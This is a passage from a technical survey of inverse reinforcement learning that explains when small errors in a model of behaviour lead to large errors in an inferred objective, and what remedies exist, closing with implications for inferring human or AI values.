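The negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However small a divergence we allow between the demonstrator and the model, some demonstrator within that limit can make the observer's estimate of θ wrong by more than half the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues construct such a demonstrator from the recorded actions. It behaves as the model predicts except in tiny intervals around those actions, where its real probabilities favour a distant θ.

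A single recorded action is enough for a small error in the model of behaviour to cause a large error in the inferred objective. Suppose a driver's destination is somewhere on a street ten blocks long, and under the model she parks near it, with a normally distributed error of about one block. She parks at block 2, so the observer infers that she is going to block 2. But suppose one in a thousand drivers bound for block 10 actually parks at that spot, within a stretch 0.002 blocks long. The probability density there is 0.001/0.002, or 0.5 per block, for drivers going to block 10, and only 0.4 for drivers going to block 2, so her parking place is better evidence for block 10.

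The model is still almost right. Its divergence from the real behaviour is about 0.03 for drivers going to block 10 and zero for everyone else. If the habit is a thousand times rarer and the spot a thousand times narrower, the density stays at 0.5 but the divergence falls to about 0.00003. This would not work if drivers had only two car parks, because the habit would then have to be common to outweigh the other evidence.

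In this example, an observer who watches many trips infers almost exactly the right destination. A driver going to block 10 parks at the misleading spot once in a thousand trips, so her average position is 9.992.

### A limit on the average error

The positive theorem requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that for every action, the graph of the logarithm of its probability against θ bends downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of −c or lower for some positive number c. In the parking model, the logarithm of the density at position *a* is

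−(a − θ)²/2 + constant

which has a second derivative of −1, so c = 1. If both the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

The drivers with the odd habit don't meet this condition. For a car parked at block 2, their log-probability has two peaks, at θ = 2 and θ = 10.

If the record is unlimited, the proof is short and needs the condition only for the observer's model. Let M(θ) be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions. The true value is θ\*, and the observer picks the value θ̂ that maximizes M.

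1. Because M bends downwards at a rate of at least c, moving from its peak to θ\* lowers it by at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)².
2. No model can give the actions a higher average log-probability than the policy that really produced them. So M(θ̂) is at most the real policy's own average.
3. The drop from M(θ̂) to M(θ\*) is therefore at most the gap between the real policy's average and M(θ\*). That gap is the KL divergence, so (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)² cannot exceed it.

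For example, if all drivers park 0.1 blocks short of where the model predicts, the divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. The theorem then limits the squared error to 0.01, so the error is at most 0.1 blocks, which is exactly the error the observer makes.

### How restrictive is log-concavity?

For the commuter with two roads, let θ be the difference in reward between them, with β = 1. If *p* is the share of mornings on the river road, the log-probability of either road bends downwards at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) as θ changes. This rate is always positive but approaches zero as the preference gets stronger, so a positive c exists only if the observer assumes a limit on how strong the preference can be.

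| Largest difference in reward allowed | Smallest share of mornings on the worse road | c | 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 per cent | 0.10 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.7 per cent | 0.0066 | 300 |
| 10 | 0.005 per cent | 0.000045 | 44,000 |

The guarantee is weak when some actions are very rare, for the same reason that rare actions made the inferred reward so sensitive earlier. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a related bound for agents who value entropy with weight τ. It again takes τ times the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward. If two policies have similar visit frequencies, these rewards are also similar, and the distance between them is at most

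τ · (number of states) · (number of actions) / (ν_min · π_min)

times the distance between the visit frequencies. Here π_min is the lowest probability of any action in the policies under consideration, and ν_min is a corresponding minimum for states. With one state and two roads, the multiplier is 20τ if each road has a probability of at least 0.1, but 2,000τ if the minimum is 0.001.

Log-concavity can also fail when decisions come in sequence, as Hong and colleagues show with a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. In a small example of the same failure, an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or enter a corridor that leads to two goals, one worth 1 and the other worth θ. Once inside, it will go to the better goal, so entering is worth the larger of 1 and θ. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the log-probability of entering is −0.31 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1, and −0.13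 at θ = 2. If the log-probability were concave in θ, its value at θ = 1 would be at least −0.22, the average of its values at θ = 0 and θ = 2.

Without log-concavity, the graph of M can have two distant peaks of almost equal height. Suppose an observer can tell from the evidence that a driver's destination is three blocks from the station, but can barely tell whether it is east or west. A slight change in her behaviour can then move the observer's answer by six blocks.

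Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a case in which the two-peak problem doesn't arise. Their agents follow maximum causal entropy, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The observer watches complete runs of the task and chooses weights by minimising a convex function, which can't have two separate minima. In the corridor example, this observer would also see which goal the agent went to, and that second choice gives the information about θ that the first choice lacks.

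The function can still be flat. The observer needs more demonstrations where the curvature is low, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. Villin and colleagues point out that the curvature is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in states the agent cannot reach, so the observer cannot learn anything about these from any number of demonstrations.

Their guarantees also hold when the model of the agent is slightly wrong. If the observer assumes the wrong noise level, for example, the bound on how badly the inferred reward performs rises by an amount proportional to how far the agent falls short of the behaviour the observer considers optimal. So for this class of agents, a small departure from the model has a small effect on performance as Villin and colleagues measure it.

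### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to two mistakes an observer might make about a person. The observer might be wrong about how the person expects the world to respond to their actions, or might underestimate how heavily the person discounts the future. In both cases, they prove that the error in the inferred reward has an upper limit, which shrinks to zero as the mistake gets smaller.

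This seems to contradict the theorem that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can lead to a badly wrong objective. We can compare the two results in the earlier example of a direct route worth 0.8 and a detour that pays 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. The agent discounts at 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. Suppose the observer knows every reward except the one on the second step, and the agent follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1. The agent's choices reveal that the detour is better by

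0.91 × 2 − 0.8 = 1.02

The observer therefore solves 0.90θ − 0.8 = 1.02 and gets θ = 2.02, which is only 1 per cent too high.

The reversal in the earlier example needed a second unknown, the size *x* of a loan that adds 0.9x to the first step and takes *x* from the second. At a discount rate of 0.90, the loan does not affect predicted behaviour, so the log-probability of the agent's choices is the same for every *x*. c is therefore zero, and Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no limit. Their assumption of log-concavity rules out exactly the changes of reward that Skalse and Abate's proof relies on.

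Skalse and Abate point out that some restrictions on the reward function avoid their theorem about the discount rate. If the agent gets a reward for only one transition, such as arriving at a goal, no two candidate reward functions differ by shaping. Even if the true reward has this form, the observer may not recover the ranking of policies exactly. A Boltzmann observer that is wrong about how the environment works can recover the ranking exactly only if the error changes behaviour in the same way as a different noise level would.

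### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The demonstrators were simulated agents with known biases, so the researchers could vary how wrong the observer's model was and compare the inferred objective with the true one. They also ran an experiment in which the demonstrator was a policy trained to imitate ten people. More accurate models of the demonstrator led to more accurate inferred rewards, which supported the positive theorem.

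In each experiment, however, the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. This is much easier than inferring a whole reward function. An observer who already knows that the player wants to land on a pad only has to work out where the pad is, and doesn't have to consider any loan, bet or unrelated goal that could explain the same flight.

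Problems of this kind do occur. For example, a driver-assistance system may know that drivers want to stay in a lane, so it only needs to learn how much distance they like to keep from the car in front. The experiments are good evidence about such problems, but weak evidence about cases where the observer doesn't know what sort of thing the agent cares about.

### How far do the two sets of theorems disagree?

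Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work:

- Plain distance between reward functions is a poor guide to whether they agree about what to do.
- The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.
- Strong log-concavity is an "opaque" condition, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether we should expect it to hold in typical circumstances.

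The seriousness of the first objection depends on what θ represents. If θ is the position of a landing pad, plain distance is the right measure, because an error of one centimetre in θ puts the craft down one centimetre from the pad's centre. But if θ is the difference in reward between two roads, a small error can reverse which road is preferred.

In the earlier example, the floods lead the observer to infer that the commuter's difference in reward is −0.004 instead of 0.004. The KL divergence is about 0.000008. If the observer assumes that the difference is between −2 and 2, then c is 0.10 and Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the error to about 0.012. The actual error is 0.008, which is within that limit. However, the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, as Skalse and Abate's theorem about continuous models allows.

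The inferred reward also looks good by the measure that Villin and colleagues use. They compute the policy of an agent who has the inferred reward and puts the same weight on entropy as the commuter, then ask how much worse it does by the commuter's own objective, including entropy. The loss is only about 0.000008 per morning, because this policy, like hers, takes each road about half the time. But an assistant that always took the road with the higher inferred reward would lose 0.004 per morning compared with always taking the other one, which is the most it could lose by its choice of road.

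The second and third objections are closely connected. Where log-concavity holds, the graph is strongly concave and has only one peak, so the best-fitting θ is unique. If shaping can change θ, the graph has a flat direction and log-concavity fails. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore cannot apply to the set of all reward functions. An observer can use it only after reducing that set to a few parameters that each affect behaviour.

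When a noisy agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features, an observer who knows how the environment works can examine the condition directly by computing Villin and colleagues' curvature for any candidate reward. The condition is therefore easier to examine than it was in 2022, but people's real objectives may not be weighted sums of features that someone has thought to list.

Neither side has measured how often small errors in the model of behaviour cause large errors in the inferred objective in practice. Other researchers have sometimes taken only the negative result from both papers, though Hong and colleagues consider their positive result arguably more important. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites the two papers together as evidence that inference can be "highly brittle" when the model of behaviour is wrong.

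### Why limits on the objective can restore stability

A much older theorem explains why restricting the possible objectives helps. Tikhonov (1943), in *On the Stability of Inverse Problems*, considered how geophysicists infer underground structure from measurements at the surface. They usually calculated the field that each plausible structure would produce and chose one whose field was close to the measurements. Tikhonov asked when a close match in the field guarantees a close match in the structure.

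By the theorem, a continuous map that is one-to-one on a compact set has a continuous inverse. When a finite list of numbers describes each object, a set of objects is compact if it is closed (it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences) and bounded (all the numbers lie within some fixed range).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the inverse is discontinuous at the behaviour of some objective R. Then there is a sequence of objectives whose behaviour converges to R's behaviour, while the objectives stay at least some fixed distance from R. Because the set is compact, part of this sequence converges to an objective R′ in the set, and R′ is also at least that distance from R. Because the map is continuous, R′ produces the limit of the behaviours, which is R's behaviour. So two different objectives produce the same behaviour, which contradicts the assumption that the map is one-to-one.

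Tikhonov applied this to the problem of inferring the shape and position of a buried body of known, uniform density from its gravitational potential at the Earth's surface. He required the body to lie inside a known bounded region and every point on its surface to be visible in a straight line from its centre of gravity. He also limited how steeply its surface could vary. P. S. Novikov had already proved that no two such bodies produce the same potential. The inference is stable under these conditions, but becomes unstable if either the bounded region or the limit on steepness is dropped.

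Mathematicians now call such a problem conditionally well-posed, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill posed problems*. The true answer must belong to a known compact set and be the only answer in that set that fits exact data. Thermopedia's list of compact sets includes bounded families with finitely many parameters, the kind Hong and colleagues used in their experiments.

### Which limits a reward function needs

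To apply the theorem to noisy choice, we first need a set of reward functions on which the behavioural model is one-to-one. If we know the noise level, we can get such a set just by removing shaping and redistribution, as in the first step of STARC.

The remaining reward functions also need a maximum length, so that their set is closed and bounded. Since both noisy models are continuous, Tikhonov's theorem then applies, and sufficiently similar behaviour implies similar objectives, as measured by plain distance.

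The maximum matters because strong preferences hide the ranking of inferior options. With β = 10, the commuters with rewards of (0, 9, 10) and (9, 0, 10) for town, river and train were almost indistinguishable. With β = 1, each takes the train on 73 per cent of mornings, but the first spends nearly all her other mornings on the river road and the second spends hers on the town road. Limiting the size of rewards relative to the noise keeps such differences visible to the observer.

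Stability under the STARC distance also requires a minimum length, because STARC divides each reward function by its length, and this division is discontinuous at zero. If every candidate has a length between some positive minimum and some maximum after the first step, the division is continuous on the whole set. Then for any error level ε there is a positive δ such that objectives more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. No continuous model has this separating property on the set of all reward functions.

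Assuming a minimum difference in value between the options rules out agents who are nearly indifferent. Suppose the observer of the two roads assumes that one is better by at least 0.2, with β = 1. A commuter who prefers the river road will then take it on at least 55 per cent of mornings, and one who prefers the town road will take the river road on at most 45 per cent. These rates differ by at least 10 percentage points, so a smaller change in behaviour cannot reverse the implied preference.

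But if a commuter's true difference is 0.004, the closest candidates are 0.2 and −0.2. The observer will infer 0.2 if the commuter takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings and −0.2 if she takes it on 49.9 per cent. The inferred difference still jumps, and the observer has only assumed that no commuter has a true difference near zero, where the jump occurs. A long enough record would expose the mistake, because a difference of 0.2 predicts that she takes the river road on 55 per cent of mornings, and she actually takes it on about 50 per cent. It takes about 400 mornings for that gap to reach two standard errors.

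Tikhonov's theorem also gives no figure for δ. It guarantees that precise enough observations lead to an accurate objective, but the precision required may be far beyond what anyone could achieve. For instance, if the observer allows differences in reward as small as 0.004, the set is still compact and the inference is still continuous, but telling the two preferences apart takes hundreds of thousands of mornings. Log-concavity is a stronger assumption that does provide a figure, because the constant c converts an error in behaviour into a limit on the error in the objective.

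## Ways to make the inference more stable

An observer who has no good reason to limit the possible objectives in advance can instead allow for small mistakes by the agent, watch it in more than one environment, add a prior or a penalty for complex rewards, or keep every objective that fits the behaviour and act on a compromise between them. Some of these methods help to find the true objective, while others only limit the harm of not knowing it.

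### Allowing a margin of loss

If a perfectly rational commuter takes the town road once in a hundred mornings, she must be indifferent between the two roads. The observer can instead accept any objective under which her behaviour loses, on average, at most 0.02 per morning compared with the best choice. With rewards between −1 and 1, taking the worse road once in a hundred mornings loses at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 per morning, so every objective that favours the river road fits her behaviour again.

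| Mornings on the river road | River reward minus town reward, no loss allowed | The same, loss of 0.02 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 to 2 | −0.020 to 2 |
| 99 per cent | 0 | −0.020 to 2 |
| 98 per cent | 0 | −0.020 to 1 |
| 90 per cent | 0 | −0.022 to 0.2 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

The range now narrows gradually as trips through town become more common. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, build a general method on this idea. They grade each candidate objective R by

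loss(R) = best possible return under R − the agent's return under R

and accept R if the loss is below a chosen threshold.

They also prove that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently in large problems. Suppose a driver turns left or right at each of 1,000 junctions. The observer assumes that every left turn is worth the same amount θ, which is between −1 and 1, and that right turns are worth nothing. If she always turns left, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if she turns right at just one junction, θ must be 0. An observer who has seen only left turns can't tell which answer is correct without checking every junction.

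Lazzati and colleagues prove that this remains true when the observer tolerates some loss, but it is then much less worrying. If all junctions are equally common and the tolerated loss is 0.02, θ lies between −0.02 and 1 for the first driver and between −0.02002 and 1 for the second. An observer has to check every junction only if they need to tell these two ranges apart.

Grading one candidate at a time also needs less data than learning the whole set. The driver's return under a candidate is the average total reward along her recorded journeys. The number of journeys needed to estimate it depends on their length, the number of features in the reward and the accuracy required, but not on the number of junctions. To find the best possible return, the observer has to know where the roads she avoids lead. If nobody has ever driven the town road, no number of recorded trips along the river can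 show whether it would give her a higher return. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues compute the lowest and highest loss that the data allow.

A small loss doesn't make an objective safe to act on. Suppose a commuter never takes the town road, and a candidate objective gives −0.01 to the river road and 0.01 to the town road. Her loss under this objective is only 0.02, so the observer accepts it. But an assistant that maximised the objective would send her through town every day.

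As with noisy choice, the observer therefore needs a minimum size for the rewards. A minimum loss can also help, and Lazzati and colleagues allow for one. If the commuter takes the river road on 99 per cent of mornings and her average loss from mistakes is known to be between 0.005 and 0.02 per morning, she cannot be indifferent. The river road is either better by at least 0.5 or worse by at most 0.02. But these limits are assumptions about the agent, and if she loses more than the observer allows, the observer will reject her true objective.

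### Watching the agent in several environments

A change of reward that has no effect on behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. In the earlier loan example, a detour added 900 to the reward on its first step and subtracted 1,000 on its second, which cancelled out at a discount rate of 0.90. Suppose floods now block the second step half the time, and the driver then goes home with the 900. The loan is now worth 900 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450 to her, so she will take the detour far more often than a driver whose objective contains no loan.

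Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), work out when two environments are enough for an agent that values entropy. A change of reward goes unnoticed only if it is potential shaping in both environments. This means that there are potentials *w* and *w̃* for which

w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown potentials. Adding the same constant to every reward always solves them. If there is no other kind of solution, the two policies together determine the reward function up to that constant, which never affects a choice in these tasks. When the discount rate is the same in both environments, this amounts to requiring that the 40-by-20 matrix of coefficients have rank 19.

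One environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state and the agent has enough control over where it goes next. To illustrate the exception Cao and colleagues identify, suppose a person is always at one of several places by day and at one of several others by night. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every daytime place and subtracting 10 from every night-time place changes none of her choices, because the next night's loss, discounted to 9, cancels each day's gain.

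These results assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues note that the answer is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives an example in which the inference can go badly wrong. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in a good state and 0 for each step in a bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, but one of the two actions raises it by a small amount β when the agent is in the bad state.

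The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But if β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and the entropy weight is 1, the agent avoids the harmful action only 50.2 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite objective avoids it 49.8 per cent of the time. An observer with only a few observations could easily confuse the two. In a third environment, an assistant can stay in the good state or leave it for one step at a time. If it has learned the opposite objective and starts in the good state, it leaves whenever it can and collects a discounted total reward of 5.3, when staying would have earned 10.

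Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace of the space of all reward functions. Any two such subspaces share one direction, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. The angle they use, the second principal angle θ₂, is the smallest angle between the two subspaces once that shared direction is removed.

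Each environment confines the true reward to a thin slab parallel to its own subspace, and the slab's thickness reflects the observer's error. The true reward lies where the slabs cross. If they cross at a right angle, this region is small, but if they are nearly parallel, it is very long. The resulting limit on the loss in a new environment is proportional to

1 / sin²(θ₂/2)

This factor is 2 at 90 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree.

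The other constants in the limit can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one of them is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. So the theorem is useful for comparing pairs of environments but rarely for certifying an inferred reward. A simulation supports using it for comparison. The observer watched two agents on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and then used the inferred reward in a south wind. The inferred reward worked better when the winds were stronger, which made the two environments more different.

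An observer who can choose the environments should pick those that reveal the most about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues first cycle through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly pick the environment in which the agent's behaviour would be most sensitive to the remaining errors in that estimate.

In tests on simulated agents in 100 random mazes with three goals each, a version of the method that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to match an observer who cycled through the mazes and saw 100. It often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wanders at random, which shows that all the places it can reach are equally rewarding.

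Even the best choice of environments cannot reveal parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of them. Villin and colleagues' limit on the loss in a new environment therefore has one term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that depends on these hidden parts and does not shrink. The agents in their main experiments also followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. Adding environments doesn't correct a wrong model of the agent, but if no single reward function can explain the agent's choices across environments, the observer has reason to suspect the model.

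### Setting the agent chosen tasks

An observer who can add known rewards to a task can measure preferences directly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person brings the same private objective to every task, and that each task adds a reward the observer knows.

Suppose the observer wants to know how much someone values being in the park compared with being at home, and the value lies between −1 and 1. In each task she can stay in the park or go home for good, and the observer adds a known bonus or fine for every step she stays. If she stays with no bonus or fine, the park is worth at least as much to her as home. The observer then imposes a fine of 0.5 to see whether she still stays, and continues in this way, halving the range each time. Seven tasks are enough to find the value to within 0.01. Her full behaviour shows what she would do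 from every starting place, so the observer can run this search for all places at once, and the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of places.

The known bonuses give the observer a unit of measurement, which a single task does not. But the search relies on the person always choosing optimally. If the park is worth 0.9 to her and she absent-mindedly goes home in the first task, the observer will search only between −1 and 0 and estimate a value near 0.

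The search also keeps moving the bonus towards the point where she is indifferent, where a noisy agent's choices are least informative. Mistakes late in the search cause only small errors, because only a small range is left. The observer could guard against early mistakes by repeating each task several times and going by the majority of her choices.

### Adding a prior or a penalty

A prior gives each objective a probability before the observer has seen any behaviour. Suppose the commuter follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1, and *x* is the difference in reward between the river road and the town road. The observer's prior for *x* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After *n* mornings, with a share *p* of them on the river road, the most probable value of *x* solves

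p − 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) = x / n

Without the prior, the right-hand side would be zero. Maximising the log-probability of the whole record minus a penalty of x²/2 gives the same *x*, so penalising large rewards has the same effect as this prior.

| Mornings on the river road | Estimate without the prior | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 3.4 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
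| 10,000 of 10,000 | infinite | 7.2 |

With 100 mornings, one trip more or less through town now changes the estimate by about 0.2 instead of making it infinite. But the estimate is also biased. If the true difference is 4.6, the observer will typically infer about 3 from 100 mornings. A longer record reduces this bias but also weakens the steadying effect.

The prior does not stabilise the estimate when choices are nearly even. The estimate is 0.004 with 501 trips along the river in 1,000 mornings and −0.004 with 499, the same as without a prior. The prior's bias also does not fade with more data for changes of reward that cannot be detected from behaviour, such as the driver's loan.

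It is hard to choose a prior that favours no conclusion. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this makes some policies more likely than others before the observer sees any behaviour.

For example, suppose the town road leads to one onward route and the river road leads to a choice of two. If every reward is drawn independently from this prior and γ = 0.9, the river road is the better choice 61 per cent of the time, because the better of two routes tends to beat a single one. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that treat all policies alike. Neither kind of prior is neutral about both rewards and behaviour. Treating all policies alike is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about the agent, but someone who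 thinks that extra options make a road more attractive may prefer the original prior.

Bayesian inference can also be unstable if the model of behaviour is slightly wrong. In the earlier example, a driver parks at block 2, and one in a thousand drivers bound for block 10 parks in that exact spot. If both destinations are equally likely beforehand, an observer who doesn't know about this habit is practically certain that she is going to block 2, while one who does gives block 10 a probability of 56 per cent. The two observers' models of behaviour are almost identical. More generally, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that two analysts of a continuous system can use arbitrarily close models, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

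Sprungk's *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2020) proves a more reassuring result. A small change in the prior or in the log-probability of the data changes the observer's final probabilities at most proportionally, although the multiplier grows as the data become more informative. The two results are compatible because they measure small errors differently. The parking habit hardly changes the overall distribution of where drivers park, but it raises the logarithm of the probability density at the observed spot by about 32. Sprungk's theorem therefore protects observers only if they can rely on their model's probability for the particular record they have, which overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

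### Keeping the whole set of objectives

The observer can also look for behaviour that does reasonably well under all the objectives that fit, rather than choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods act on any objective that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss over the whole set, and average-case methods minimise the average loss.

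The average is easy to act on because returns are sums of rewards. For a given policy,

average loss = average of the best possible returns − the policy's return under the average objective

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best compromise is the optimal policy for the average objective, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. The feasible set is unbounded, so they average over a bounded part of it. They derive explicit formulas for the centroid under each of the three standard behavioural models.

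Averaging alone doesn't remove the jump if the observer assumes that people choose perfectly. Suppose a commuter can take the train, the river road or the town road, and the reward for each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If she always takes the train, the average over all objectives that fit is 0.5 for the train and −0.25 for each road. If she takes the river road one morning in a hundred, only objectives that rate the river road and the train equally still fit. The average becomes 0.33 for the train and the river road, and −0.33 for the town road. The STARC distance between the two averages is 0.5. To avoid this jump, the observer would have to allow a margin of loss in her choices before averaging.

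Observing people who are known to choose imperfectly can narrow the set of possible objectives. Suppose one commuter always takes the best option, the train, which is worth 10 each morning. A second commuter has the same objective but takes the river road, and the observer knows that this choice is at most 1 worse than the best option. The river road must then be worth at least 9, which the observer could not have learned from the first commuter's behaviour.

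*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn when nobody chooses optimally. The method assumes a known limit on each person's loss and keeps only the objectives under which every person's loss is within their limit. Adding more people can shrink this set of objectives but can't enlarge it.

Kim and colleagues prove that behaviour that is optimal under the true objective is nearly optimal under every remaining objective if some mixture of the people behaves almost optimally and the limits on their losses are small. This can also hold when nobody behaves close to optimally, but then every badly wrong objective must conflict with at least one person's limit, which requires limits close to the people's actual losses. By contrast, methods that fit a single reward by maximum likelihood tend to give high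 rewards to whatever people do often, and Kim and colleagues construct cases in which such a method stays wrong by a fixed amount.

If someone loses more than the stated limit, the observer may discard their true objective. The set of remaining objectives always includes the one that rewards everything equally, so the observer still needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Finding the objective or limiting the harm

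Suppose an observer has seen a commuter take the train every morning. The observer knows that her rewards for the town road, the river road and the train are either (0, 9, 10) or (9, 0, 10). A strike then stops the trains, and an assistant has to pick a road for her.

- A margin of loss doesn't help, because her behaviour is optimal under both objectives.
- A prior gives an answer, but the answer comes entirely from the prior. If it gives the first objective a probability of 70 per cent and that figure is right, sending her along the river loses 2.7 on average.
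- An assistant that minimises the worst case tosses a coin. It loses 4.5 on average whichever objective is hers, instead of risking a loss of 9 every time.
- If the observer had watched her during an earlier strike, one morning would have settled the question for a perfectly rational commuter, and almost settled it for one who follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

Of these methods, only watching her in a different environment identifies the true objective. The prior and the coin toss are ways to manage the risk of not knowing it.

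A second scheme by Amin and colleagues limits the harm to a fixed total without ever finding the objective. An assistant acts for a person in a series of tasks that it doesn't choose. The person demonstrates the best behaviour only when the assistant's plan is worse than hers by more than a set amount.

The assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of objectives, that contains every objective still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws a smaller one around the rest. With 10 states and a tolerated loss of 0.1 per step, the assistant provably needs at most about 860 corrections, however many tasks follow. This limit assumes that the person notices every serious mistake and always demonstrates the best behaviour. If every task is the same as the first, the assistant can copy the person's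 first demonstration and never need another correction, but it learns nothing more about her objective.

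## What this means for recovering an agent's true values

One proposal for getting machines to act as people want is to let them infer people's objectives from behaviour. Developers could also try to infer what an AI system is pursuing from what it does. The instability of such inferences suggests a pessimistic argument about both plans:

1. An observer knows an agent's behaviour only approximately.
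2. The observer's model of how values lead to behaviour is only approximately right.
3. Under small errors of either kind, the inferred objective can be far from the true one.
4. People or machines will rely on the inferred objective in situations unlike those observed, where the difference matters.

If these premises hold, an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has no guarantee of recovering its true values. The inference could still work well most of the time.

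### Can an observer know the behaviour exactly?

An observer can sometimes measure very small differences in a machine's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of a language model can compute the exact probability it gives to every possible next word after a given text. Measuring a commuter's choices that precisely would mean watching them for hundreds of thousands of mornings, which nobody can do.

This removes the error only for the texts the observer tries. If a model gives acceptable answers to 1,000 requests drawn at random from real use, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of requests. At a million requests a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 failures a day. Tests that differ from real use don't establish this limit.

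Even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation would still need a correct model of how it chooses.

### Can an observer learn how the agent chooses?

The observer could try to learthe behavioural model together with the objective, instead of assuming it, and prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, their term for a behavioural model. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, which they assume the observer knows perfectly.

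If the planner could be anything, every reward function is compatible with the person's observed policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output π. So the observer cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant does for the person, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three trivial explanations of a commuter's behaviour are very simple by this measure:

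- She wants nothing, and her planner just outputs what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the lowest immediate reward.

The trivial explanations are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit her behaviour. A few more lines apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy, and another few turn that policy into the trivial explanation. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

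Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish an objective from its opposite. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. One pair might describe a commuter who likes the train and is good at getting what she wants, and the other a commuter who hates the train and is bad at avoiding it. Reversing a sign takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

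These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair is a single symbol. They hold in any language where a short program can perform operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number. Occam's razor still fails if it counts running time as well as program length. It also fails if it penalises only complex planners or only complex rewards, because each trivial explanation has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward.

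Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the trivial ones. Their evidence is that human biases have many arbitrary details. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about reversed signs doesn't need the conjecture, so simplicity would still not determine what the commuter likes even if the conjecture were false.

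People still judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. One might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out the commuter who hates the train but takes it every day. An observer who makes such assumptions can learn a great deal from behaviour, but behaviour cannot justify the assumptions.

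### How the two problems compound

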